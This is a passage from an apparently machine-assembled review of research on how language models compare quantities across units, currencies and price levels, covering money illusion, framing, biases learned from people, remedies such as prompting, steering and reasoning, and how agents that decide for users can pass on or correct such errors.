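| 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

The models were wrong 7% or 8% of the time even when one quantity was three to ten times the other. They also tended to do worse when a question mixed metric and imperial units. When Sasaki and colleagues swapped the order of the two quantities, the smallest base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, changed its answer in 6% of cases.

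### Adding up cues instead of converting

A model that accurately converted both quantities to metres would not make these errors. Sasaki and colleagues propose that the models instead add up rough cues, mainly which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit.

Suppose a model compares two lengths by giving 2 points to the one with the larger number and 3 points to the one with the larger unit. It correctly chooses 1.2 m over 110 cm, by 3 points to 2, but it also wrongly chooses 1.2 m over 130 cm by the same score. It correctly chooses 9 m over 2 cm, since both cues favour 9 m. To choose 5,000 cm over 1.2 m, it would need another cue about rough size, such as whether one number is more than 1,000 times the other.

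To test this idea, Sasaki and colleagues measured each model's preference between two answers as the difference between the log probabilities of "110 cm" and "1.2 m", then checked how well various quantities predicted it. The table shows the share of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences that each set of predictors explained for metric lengths. Close cases are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

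| Predictors | All cases | Close cases |
|---|---|---|
| The correct margin | 69% | 2% |
| Each quantity converted to a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Exact numeral difference and exact unit difference | 71% | 6% |
| Only the signs of those two differences | 82% | 76% |

The signs record which number and which unit is larger, but not by how much. In close cases, the signs predicted the model's preference far better than the exact differences did.

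The 2% figure understates how much the correct margin explains. Sasaki and colleagues fitted a straight line to all the comparisons, including some with very large margins, and such a line predicts almost no preference in any close case. A model that always answered correctly, with the same confidence every time, would therefore also have scored badly. But the straight line is only part of the explanation, because the margin still explained little in close cases when they allowed for curves that rise steeply around zero.

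Some of the 76% may come from correct comparisons, because the study's definitions allow the close cases to include pairs in the same unit, where the number cue alone gives the right answer. If two close metric lengths have different units, the larger number must belong to the smaller unit. The number and unit cues then always conflict, and a model that relied on their signs would consistently favour one of them.

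In all six models for which Sasaki and colleagues report this result, the signs explained between 35% and 54% of the variance that the correct margin left unexplained. This share showed no clear decline from the smallest model to the largest. For lengths that mixed metric and imperial units, it fell to 14% in Qwen3-4B-Base. This may be because some of those units, such as the yard and the metre, are nearly the same size, so knowing which is larger adds little information.

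### Changing the model's activations

A cue can predict a model's answer without causing it. Sasaki and colleagues therefore intervened on the model's activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer while it processes a text. The method works as follows:

1. Give the model a comparison and stop at one layer, after it has read the second unit.
2. Apply a rotation to the activations that separates them into a part for the numeral difference, a part for the unit difference and a remainder.
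3. Replace the numeral part with the one from another comparison, and the unit part with the one from a third.
4. Reverse the rotation, let the remaining layers run and see which quantity the model names.

For example, the model might start with 9 m and 2 cm. The numeral part could come from a comparison of 500 cm with 5 m, where the numeral difference is 2, and the unit part could come from a comparison of 3 mm with 8 m, where the unit difference is −3. These differences add up to −1, so if the two parts hold them, the model should now name the second quantity, 2 cm.

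Sasaki and colleagues trained the rotation on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new ones, half of which should have changed the model's answer. They also trained rotations for other ways of dividing the information. On matched examples, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer 89% of the time when they swapped the numeral and unit differences, 81% when they swapped the two quantities on a common scale, and 78% when they swapped the two numbers and two units separately. Random rotations did no better than chance.

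This is good evidence that the differences between the numbers and between the units affect the answer. But 81% is far above chance, so the model also seems to have some information about the converted quantities. Sasaki and colleagues accept that one model may use both rough cues and exact calculation.

The evidence that the model uses rough cues comes from its errors and from how well the signs of the numeral and unit differences predict its preferences, not from the intervention. The intervention's predictions come from adding the exact differences, which is the correct rule. A model that did this precisely would never make a mistake, even without converting anything to metres.

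### Is a price level like a unit?

One can think of last year's dollar and today's dollar as two units of different sizes. Suppose a woman earned $50,000 last year and earns $52,000 now, and prices have risen by 6%. The same formula applies:

margin = (log 50,000 − log 52,000) + log 1.06 ≈ −0.017 + 0.025 = 0.008

The margin is positive, so last year's salary was worth more. A model that gave more weight to the salaries than to the price level would choose this year's salary, as someone with money illusion would.

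Ordinary raises and inflation rates produce margins very close to zero, where the models in Sasaki's study did worst. If those models handled price levels as they handle units, they would make many mistakes about pay. This is only a hypothesis, since the experiments did not involve money and the models were small and had to answer immediately. Price levels also change, unlike the size of a centimetre.

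There is some evidence that the hypothesis does not apply to larger models. In the survey by Ciganovic and colleagues, the models almost always ranked the best and worst house sales correctly, even though the two differed by only 4% in real terms, a margin of about 0.02.

### Hotel rooms priced in two currencies

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro to book hotel rooms in Hong Kong for a user. Each of the 240 questions described two rooms, A and B, that could differ in view, floor, price and four other features. The models could answer only A or B.

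From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each model was willing to pay for each feature. They fitted a standard model of choice, in which every feature adds to or subtracts from a room's appeal:

willingness to pay = appeal added by the feature / appeal lost per extra Hong Kong dollar

If access to the hotel club adds as much appeal as HK$800 takes away, the model would pay up to HK$800 for it.

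They then restated all the prices in US dollars, so rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night were listed at about $208 to $416. Most estimates remained similar when converted back. The exceptions included a higher value for club access from GPT-4o and one run in which Llama 3.3 70B appeared to prefer lower floors.

If Gemini 3.1 Pro had responded only to the numbers, its choices would have been very different. With prices in Hong Kong dollars, it valued club access at about HK$790, averaged over both orders of the options. With prices in US dollars, it would then have been willing to pay up to $790, or about HK$6,100. The largest price difference in the experiment was $208, so it would have chosen the room with club access almost regardless of price.

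However, both rooms in a question were always priced in the same currency, so the models never had to convert anything. A model could notice that one room cost 25% more than the other and make the same choice in either currency without knowing the exchange rate. The experiment shows that the models can adapt to a change in the scale of all prices, not that they can compare a price in Hong Kong dollars with one in US dollars.

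The descriptions of the rooms mattered much more than the currency. When Reusens and colleagues added praise for the harbour view, including its sunsets and the boats of famous people, Gemini 3.1 Pro valued the view nearly twice as much, and the other two models valued it more than four times as much. Shortening the description of the club roughly halved its value. These changes are partly reasonable, because a club that serves breakfast and cocktails is worth more than one that might not. But the models responded strongly to longer descriptions, which a hotel can easily write.

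A shopping experiment with GPT-4o also found no unit effect when two forms of the same number appeared side by side. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models recommend one of two products that were identical except for wording, and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. The price premium at that point measures the effect of the wording. For equivalent numbers, such as 4.8 out of 5 and 9.6 out of 10, or 25% and 1 in 4, the premium was between 0% and 0.2%.

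By contrast, GPT-4o would pay about 22% more for headphones when the page said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep them than when it said that 1 out of 10 returns them. The two statements are equivalent if every buyer either keeps or returns the headphones, so the model could ignore a change of scale and still respond to a change from gains to losses. The premium was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and zero for Llama 3.3 70B.

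### Facts remembered in dollars

Models do much worse when they have to recall an amount and convert it themselves. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models (from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse families) for facts such as Australia's GDP per capita in 2021. When the question named no currency, the models answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time. For food prices, they always used the country's customary unit of weight, kilograms or pounds.

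The researchers then asked for the same GDP figures in each of 112 currencies. They scored each answer as 100 minus its percentage error, with a minimum of zero, so an estimate that was off by 24% would get 76 points. The table gives approximate average scores, calculated from the percentage changes they report. Large models have at least 70 billion parameters.

| Condition | Large models | Small models |
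|---|---|---|
| US dollars, immediate answer | 75 | 53 |
| Other currencies, immediate answer | 21 | 12 |
| Other currencies, explanation before the answer | 75 | 30 |
| Other currencies, separate question for each step | 75 | 37 |

To answer in another currency, a model must recall the figure in dollars, recall the exchange rate, and multiply. The large models must have known both the figure and the rate reasonably well, because their scores recovered fully once they could write out the steps, but they could not combine the two in an immediate answer. The small models also improved when they could write out the steps, but their scores remained far below their scores in dollars.

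Writing the prompt in the currency's language did not solve the problem. With a Korean prompt and amounts in won, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower than in dollars.

These are errors of recall and arithmetic rather than framing effects, but they can cause one. Suppose a user in Hanoi asks an agent whether 2 million dong is a fair price for a repair. If the agent has learned typical prices in dollars and converts them badly, its answer will depend on which currency the user mentions.

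When explaining their answers, the models started from US dollars in 91% of the currency questions. This made the answers much longer, and the large models' answers cost about four times as much as immediate ones. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can avoid most of this by looking up the exchange rate and using a calculator, but the agent still has to notice that it should.

### An hour's wait in four languages

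The language of a prompt can change how models value money even when the currency stays the same. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models, all now old, act as assistants for a user who had just arrived at an appointment and could get a refund for waiting longer. The model had to accept or decline the offer. The researchers varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and found the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

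The table shows this amount for a wait of 60 minutes.

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

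For Llama 3.3 70B, changing from English to Chinese raised the amount more than a thousandfold. Cedro and colleagues point out that the pattern does not match differences in the cost of living, which a model might reasonably consider if it inferred from the language where the user lives. The figures above €1,000 may reflect a tendency to say no in a given language rather than a very high value for an hour of the user's time.

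Some models also declined refunds of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 even though they accepted slightly smaller ones. DeepSeek-V3 did this clearly in the waiting scenario, which is a mistake because the larger refund required the same wait. The prompts gave every amount in euros and cents, so the odd wording of "10 euros and 0 cents" may have caused the refusals, but nobody has tested this.

Asking the models to reason before answering greatly reduced these refusals and made the models less likely to turn down free money, such as €1,000 for waiting no time. But reasoning also lowered the accepted refund for all six models, and Mixtral's fell from €7.95 to €0.55. An hour of waiting has no correct price, so the lower amounts are not necessarily an improvement. Cedro and colleagues did not test whether reasoning also reduced the differences between languages.

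### Rating one sum or several

A model's sense of how large a sum is also depends on whether it sees other sums. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models with the usual chat training how they would feel about winning or losing amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They described the ratings with a curve:

rating = b × amount^r

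Here b is the rating for £1, and r measures how strongly the rating responds to the amount. If r is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, and if r is close to 0, the amount hardly affects the rating.

When the models rated each sum in a separate prompt, r was between 0.01 and 0.37. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the fitted curve gives a rating of about 18 for winning £1 and 29 for winning £10. When this model rated all the sums in a single prompt, r rose to 0.96, and the curve gives about 5 for £1 and 42 for £10. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, the other model Marks and Vollberg tested this way, changed even more.

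Part of the change may come from the format, because a list of 40 outcomes encourages a model to spread its ratings over the scale. But r also rose, though by a smaller amount, when the models rated one sum at a time with their earlier ratings in view. The researchers found the same pattern with percentage changes in a stock price.

Nobody can say how a language model should feel about £10, so these ratings are not errors in themselves. They also had little to do with the models' choices. Five of the nine models took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than a guaranteed amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. The choices may have followed the amounts more closely than the ratings did because each choice put two options side by side, while the ratings were made separately.

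*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses two invented currencies to test whether models copy an irrational preference that a prompt attributes to people. Nobody asked models to rate the same sum in both pounds and pence.

### Task, size or room to reason

The hotel experiment, which went well, required no conversion, whereas the GDP questions, which went badly, required the model to recall two figures and multiply them. Model size alone cannot explain the different results, because Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both. The chance to reason before answering cannot explain them either, because the model had to answer immediately in both.

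When a task requires conversion, performance depends on both the model's size and whether it can write out its reasoning. On the GDP questions, large models recovered fully once they could write out the steps, while small ones recovered only partly. GPT-4o handled ratings out of 5 and out of 10 without written reasoning, but that conversion only requires doubling.

The models in the length study were small and had to answer without reasoning first. When Sasaki and colleagues gave similar questions to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason, it often converted the units explicitly. Asked about 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. The researchers looked only at sample answers and report no accuracy for this model. Its task may have been easier than the GDP questions given to the small models, because the conversion rate for centimetres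 is the same in every text, while exchange rates are harder to remember.

Other evidence suggests that immediate answers understate what a model can work out. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters contain fairly accurate information about which of two numbers is larger, but that the models' own answers were substantially less accurate.

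Framing effects also depend on the form of the question. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed framing effects when choices were presented as stories. When the same kind of problem was purely mathematical, both models calculated that the options were equivalent and gave that answer every time. The framing effects were evidently not due to a lack of reasoning ability, since o3 could reason about the stories as well.

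The hotel results may also somewhat overstate how well models do, because Reusens and colleagues had to leave out four smaller models. Some of these kept choosing the first room regardless of its features, or appeared to prefer higher prices, so the researchers could not sensibly estimate their willingness to pay. An agent that runs on a small model to save money could therefore do much worse than the published estimates suggest.

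A better test would price one room in Hong Kong dollars and the other in US dollars, and compare the same models' answers with and without reasoning. The GDP results suggest that large models would avoid most conversion errors when the exchange rate is known and they can reason before answering.

The same may not hold for inflation. A model can see from the labels "cm" and "m", or "HK$" and "US$", that it has to convert. Last year's dollars and today's dollars have the same label, which may help explain the models' answers to the bookseller problem.

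## Why models reproduce human biases, and what reduces them

A model can misjudge an amount because it recalls or calculates badly. It can also favour nominal figures because it has learned that people do, and better arithmetic would not correct that.

Models learn from people in several ways. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn from text written mostly by people. During post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly by training it on example answers and partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Later, a prompt can describe what people think or do.

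### Copying what people chose

Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih studied prompts of this kind in *Mimicry without understanding*, using two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana. They told the models that the two trade one for one but that people prefer, for instance, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In half of the runs, they reversed the preference.

The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a sure amount of 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. Because the currencies are equal in value, the lottery always pays the equivalent of 10. A model therefore loses nothing by taking 10 Tenits instead, but gives up half the expected value by taking 5.

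The model followed the reported preference in 37.5% of runs when doing so did not lower the expected value, taking the sure amount if it was in the popular currency but not if it was in the other. It still followed the preference in 17.0% of runs when doing so halved the expected value.

Following other people can be sensible, since they may know something about Tenits that the prompt leaves out, but it can't justify taking 5 Tenits over a lottery that pays at least 10 Tanas. The 5 Tenits are better only if a Tenit is worth more than two Tanas, a premium of over 100%. Preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas implies a premium of at least 9%, and nothing in the prompt suggested that it was as high as 100%.

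In a second study, the prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, 111 to 109, and 413 to 407. These choices don't show a preference for Tenits, because someone who valued the two currencies equally, or even valued a Tana at 1% more than a Tenit, would have made all four.

The models still favoured the chosen currency, about as strongly as in the first study. GPT-4o inferred in every written answer that people preferred it. The prompt encouraged this inference by stating that people "tend to treat them differently", so a trusting reader might have looked for a preference that isn't in the numbers, but that doesn't justify choosing the currency at a loss.

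A similar mistake could produce money illusion. When people choose between two raises offered in the same year, they rightly take the larger one, because inflation affects both equally. A model can't learn from these choices how to compare raises from years with different inflation. If it learned simply that people prefer larger raises, it would get those comparisons wrong. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

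### Reading research about a bias

Yechiam and Tarabeih also studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They described to the models a fictitious experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that paid $6 on tails and cost between $2 and $7 on heads. In some runs they said that most participants avoided losses, and in others that most gladly took the bets. The models' choices shifted toward the behavior described. The number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made no difference, although the larger experiment would be much better evidence.

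The models then read the abstract of a real research paper before deciding on such bets. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated loss aversion from the point at which a run stopped accepting them:

λ = ½ × (6 / smallest loss rejected + 6 / largest loss accepted)

A run that accepts a possible loss of $5 but rejects one of $6 has a λ of ½ × (1 + 1.2) = 1.1. Such a run takes every bet that gains money on average, so a λ of 1.1 means practically no loss aversion.

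GPT-4o's average λ, a measure of loss aversion, was 1.09 when it had no paper to read. After it read the abstract of a review that put people's λ at 1.96, its λ rose to 1.79. At about that level, a model turns down an even chance of winning $6 or losing $4, which is worth $1 on average. Reading the full text of the same review raised λ to 1.52. After GPT-4o read an abstract reporting almost no loss aversion in people, its λ was 1.04. Qwen's λ differed less, at 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

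The models showed more loss aversion after reading that it was strong, even though the papers described it as a bias. This may be because the prompt told them to answer using "only" the information provided, which they may have treated as a request to answer as the participants would.

A result from Bini and colleagues suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They gave twelve older models a summary of prospect theory, which describes loss aversion and other human errors, and added that a rational investor should avoid these mistakes. With the summary and warning added to the prompt, the share of rational answers to three questions about risk was about 29 percentage points lower.

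Published work on money illusion might therefore make models more prone to it, but these experiments don't prove that it does. They put the research in the prompt, whereas the 1997 survey is at most one of a very large number of training documents. Articles about the survey also contain the correct answers as well as the human mistakes.

The risk is more direct for an agent that searches the web. If the agent is comparing two job offers and finds an article about how workers respond to nominal raises, the article enters its prompt, as the loss aversion papers did.

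### Preferences, beliefs and training

Bini and colleagues asked each model every question 100 times. They found opposite trends for beliefs and preferences in models from 2022 to 2024, so these trends are now mostly of historical interest.

One preference question has two versions. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both versions, the model chooses between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000.

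Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B gave the consistent answer every time.

The table shows how many questions each of the four large models answered in a human-like or rational way in a clear majority of runs.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
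|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These models gave rational answers about preferences 23 percentage points less often than their predecessors, and rational answers about beliefs 41 points more often. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, they were rational 33 points less often on preferences and 24 points more often on beliefs. The larger models also gave more human-like answers about preferences than the smaller ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The size comparison is doubtful for OpenAI, because Bini and colleagues count GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 without knowing its size.

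One conjecture is that newer and larger models have more human-like preferences because they rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. Another is that more data and computing power help models find the statistical facts needed to answer belief questions.

The money illusion survey fits the second conjecture better than the first. The 2025 models ranked the house sales correctly far more often than people did, as expected if models have improved at questions with a right answer. But when choosing a contract, the clearest preference question in the survey, they picked the indexed one at least as often as people did under every wording. If training had given the models human preferences, their choices would have been closer to people's.

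Bini and colleagues can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because all twelve of their models were trained with it. A better comparison is between a base model, which has only been pretrained, and its post-trained version. Binz, Akata and colleagues made this comparison for the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They used records of 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments and measured the probability each model gave to what each person did.

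The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average loss from post-training was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning. But the loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, the opposite of what one would expect from the conjecture about human feedback.

The two findings can both be true. The experiments that Binz and colleagues collected include tasks besides gambles, such as deciding whether "seaplane" is a word, so a model could predict people worse on average and still take on a few of their habits with gambles. Post-training can also make a model more human-like if that is its purpose. Centaur, a model trained on human answers from many of these experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

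Another experiment suggests that differences between models come mainly from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, including framing and anchoring.

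Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining than from the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their pretraining data may not be the only reason. The experiment didn't involve human ratings either, so it doesn't directly test Bini and colleagues' conjecture. But it suggests that developers can't rely on better example answers alone to remove a bias.

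Some apparently human biases in models may come from recall of one famous question. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports tests of a model called Jev on a classic gain-loss problem and an edited version of it. Jev nearly always chose the certain option in both, but the probabilities it returned for each option depended strongly on the frame. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the risky option in the original problem but lowered it by an average of 10.67 points in the edited version. A stable human-like attitude to losses would not change direction after an edit, so recall may explain part of the result on the original problem.

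More recent models don't always show biases in the same direction as humans. In Kraishan's experiment, the framing effect was reliably the reverse of the human one, averaging 34% of the answer scale. Loss aversion also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, although results varied widely across its five scenarios. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained models so heavily to sound rational that the models overcorrect, but he did not test this.

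Overcorrection would also be an error in questions about money. A model that treats every nominal gain as suspect might choose a 2% raise with no inflation over a 7% raise with 4% inflation, although the second raises real pay by 2.9%.

### Telling a model to be rational

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bini and colleagues told each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. The gain is modest, because the large models gave human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

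The instruction might be even less effective against money illusion. An investor who follows expected utility theory judges final wealth instead of gains and losses, but can still count that wealth in nominal dollars. An instruction to compare what each option will buy would address the error more directly, but nobody appears to have tested one on the money illusion survey.

Bini and colleagues also added a four-step procedure to the rational-investor prompt:

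1. List every level of wealth that an option could lead to.
2. Work out the utility of each.
3. Multiply each utility by its probability.
4. Add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

This brought no further gain on the three questions about risk. However, the study's answer template put the choice first and limited the explanation to fewer than 50 words. Models that followed the template had to choose before working through the steps, so this was a weak test of the procedure.

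More information did not help in a forecasting task either. Three large models predicted the next value of a random series fairly well from a chart of its past. After Bini and colleagues told them the formula behind the series, the models made the typical human mistake of overestimating how long each value would persist. People in the original experiment forecast equally well with and without such information.

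Prompts meant to reduce bias seem to work better for some biases than for others. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick whichever option came first, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a set of judgment problems that includes anchoring and sunk costs.

### When an instruction changes too much

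An instruction can also turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model from 2024. They asked it to choose between two equally risky projects, one with a net present value (the value today of its future income minus its costs) of $12 million and the other with $7 million. The first is better regardless of someone's attitude to risk.

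Gemma first chose the correct project, but switched to the $7 million project at some point as Chen and colleagues told it to be more risk-averse, in steps from 10% upwards. Instructions about risk also made it wrongly answer the factual question of whether bond prices fall when interest rates rise.

To find out why, the researchers analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that translates the few thousand numbers at one layer into 131,072 features. Most features are zero for any given text, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as risk aversion or monetary policy. When they prompted the model to be more risk-averse, the features for hedging and market risk became more active, while those for capital budgeting and the cost of capital, concepts the model needed to compare the projects, became less active.

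Researchers can also change one feature directly, which is a form of activation steering:

new activations = old activations + α × direction of the feature

Here α sets the strength of the change. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the risk-aversion feature this way, Gemma chose more cautiously between a stock fund and government bonds, but it still chose the $12 million project at every strength they tried.

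Gemma is small and had to answer with a single digit, so a stronger model with room to reason might not make this mistake. Chen and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-5.5 only on choices between risky and safe investments. Its choices also changed abruptly instead of gradually as the instruction became stronger, even when the requested risk aversion rose one percentage point at a time.

An instruction to watch out for inflation could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose inflation is 4%, and an agent compares a deposit that pays 5% with a bond that pays 2% on top of inflation. The deposit earns about 1% in real terms and the bond 2%. An agent that deducts inflation from both figures will put the bond's return at about −2% and choose the deposit. It would therefore be more useful to tell the agent to check first whether a figure is nominal or real.

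Steering has drawbacks of its own. Huang and colleagues used it to reduce the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Steering hardly affected Llama's other abilities, but steering against judgment biases lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points. It also requires access to the model's activations, which companies selling closed models normally do not give customers.

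Someone also has to know which feature to change. Gemma wrongly predicted that interest rates on short-term government debt would rise during the 2008 financial crisis. Strengthening a feature for central bank bond purchases corrected the forecast. But Chen and colleagues chose that feature after seeing the error, and an investor in 2008 would not have known which one to pick.

### Longer reasoning and calculators

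Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this removes biases, Kraishan allowed models up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning, where a token is a word or part of a word. He compared each reasoning model with a similar one that did not reason, or with the same model with its reasoning turned off.

The reasoning models were no less biased than the other models. Averaged over six biases, their answers shifted more by 3.1% of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% less to 7.4% more. This is consistent with a small reduction in bias on these problems, but not a large one.

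The experiment provides less evidence about long reasoning than its token limits suggest, because the models did not keep to the intended lengths. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens under every limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the lowest limit. Current agents can reason for much longer than the models did in this experiment.

A more specific instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, looked slightly more promising. When Kraishan gave it to the models, anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested for it. But the average reduction was only 1.5% of the scale, compared with a total anchoring effect of 16%, and could be due to chance.

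Reasoning can also make biases worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt, in four small models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Asking the models to explain before choosing strengthened this bias in all four and reversed its direction in one.

Reasoning is more clearly useful when the calculation is the hard part. Large models did far better at converting GDP figures into other currencies when they could write out the steps. Reasoning should also help when a user states the inflation rate and asks for the real value of a raise. It is less clear that reasoning helps a model ignore an irrelevant number, because the model can reason its way to an answer near that number.

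No one appears to have tested whether giving a model a calculator or letting it run code reduces money illusion. Either should prevent the errors that come from subtracting inflation instead of dividing by the price level.

But a calculator only does the sums the model gives it. In the bookseller problem, it would confirm that Tom's nominal profit was larger, and the exact figures might make a model more confident in the wrong answer. The model first has to notice that the two stores' costs are in dollars of different value. A tool that requires a date for every amount and adjusts for inflation automatically would handle this better.

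### Answering related questions together

Yechiam and Tarabeih also tried a remedy that psychologists use with people. They repeated the coin-toss experiment but had GPT-4o decide on all six bets at once instead of one after another. The description of other people's behaviour then affected its choices only when the possible gain and loss were equal. Rejecting such a bet costs nothing on average, so GPT-4o no longer gave up money to follow others.

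A list of bets that differ only in the possible loss draws attention to that loss. For money illusion, one could ask about the same raise at inflation rates of 0%, 4% and 8%, so that only inflation varies, which is the factor a biased answer neglects. An agent could write such a list itself before giving advice.

Putting related questions in one prompt is not always enough. Bini and colleagues presented both versions of the $1,000 and $2,000 problem together, and three of the four large models still contradicted themselves in every run. Their prompt told the models to treat the scenarios as completely separate, which discouraged the comparison that might have revealed the contradiction. The coin tosses also differed in only one number, while the two versions of this problem look quite different until someone adds up the final amounts. An agent that compares job offers or savings accounts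 would probably gain most from this method if it converted every option into the same year's money before listing them side by side.

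## Agents that advise, invest and buy for a person

When a person uses an agent, the final decision depends on both of them. The agent might prevent a mistake the person would have made alone, or make one the person would have avoided. Researchers can find out which happens by comparing the frame shift among people who decide alone with the frame shift in final decisions when similar people use an agent.

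The agent passes the bias on if the two shifts are equal, enlarges it if the shift is larger with the agent, and corrects at least part of it if the shift is smaller.

Suppose 60% of sellers choose a fixed-price contract after reading a description in nominal terms, and 40% after reading one in real terms. Each seller now tells an agent which contract she wants, and the agent signs one. The share of fixed-price contracts is then:

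share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of sellers who ask for the fixed price. The agent signs a fixed-price contract with probability a for a seller who asked for one, and with probability b for a seller who asked for the indexed contract.

| What the agent does | a | b | Fixed price, nominal description | Fixed price, real description | Frame shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every request | 1 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
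| Explains inflation, so that half of the sellers who wanted a fixed price change their minds | 0.5 | 0 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Reads the description too, and overrides a quarter of the requests for an indexed contract when the wording is nominal | 1 | 0.25 (nominal), 0 (real) | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

An agent that learns only which contract the seller wants can't enlarge the bias. Its a and b are the same under both descriptions, so the frame shift is 20 × (a − b) points, at most 20. The agent can enlarge the bias only if it reads the description itself, or if the seller's request reflects the wording more strongly than her own choice would have.

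A small frame shift doesn't show that an agent's decisions are good. An agent that always chose the option with the largest nominal value, however the page described it, would have a frame shift of zero and complete money illusion. An agent can also overcorrect. Someone who understands inflation may still prefer a bank balance that never falls, and an agent that bought stocks for her anyway would override her wishes.

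Nobody appears to have measured any of the three outcomes for money illusion. On the contract problem, the frame shift was 40 points for the models that Ciganovic and colleagues tested and 22 points for the Americans surveyed in 1997. That difference could be due to chance, and no seller in either study used an agent. Studies of financial advice and online shopping come closer to real delegation, but they examine habits other than money illusion.

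### How a nominal figure reaches the decision

A person can state a goal in nominal terms. Suppose a woman asks an agent to help her retire in 20 years with $500,000. If prices rise by 3% a year, that sum will then buy what about $277,000 buys today. An agent that plans for exactly $500,000 has done what she asked. But if she was thinking of today's prices, she would need about $903,000, and the agent has built her mistake into its plan. The agent could ask her whether she meant $500,000 in today's prices.

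The figure can also come from a web page that only the agent reads. A bank might advertise that savings grow by 27.6% in five years, which is 5% a year. With 4% inflation, the real gain over the five years is about 4.9%. An inflation-indexed bond that pays 1.5% a year on top of inflation would gain 7.7% in real terms over the same period, but the number on its page is much smaller. If the agent chooses the savings account because its advertised number is larger, the mistake is entirely the agent's, since the principal never saw either page.

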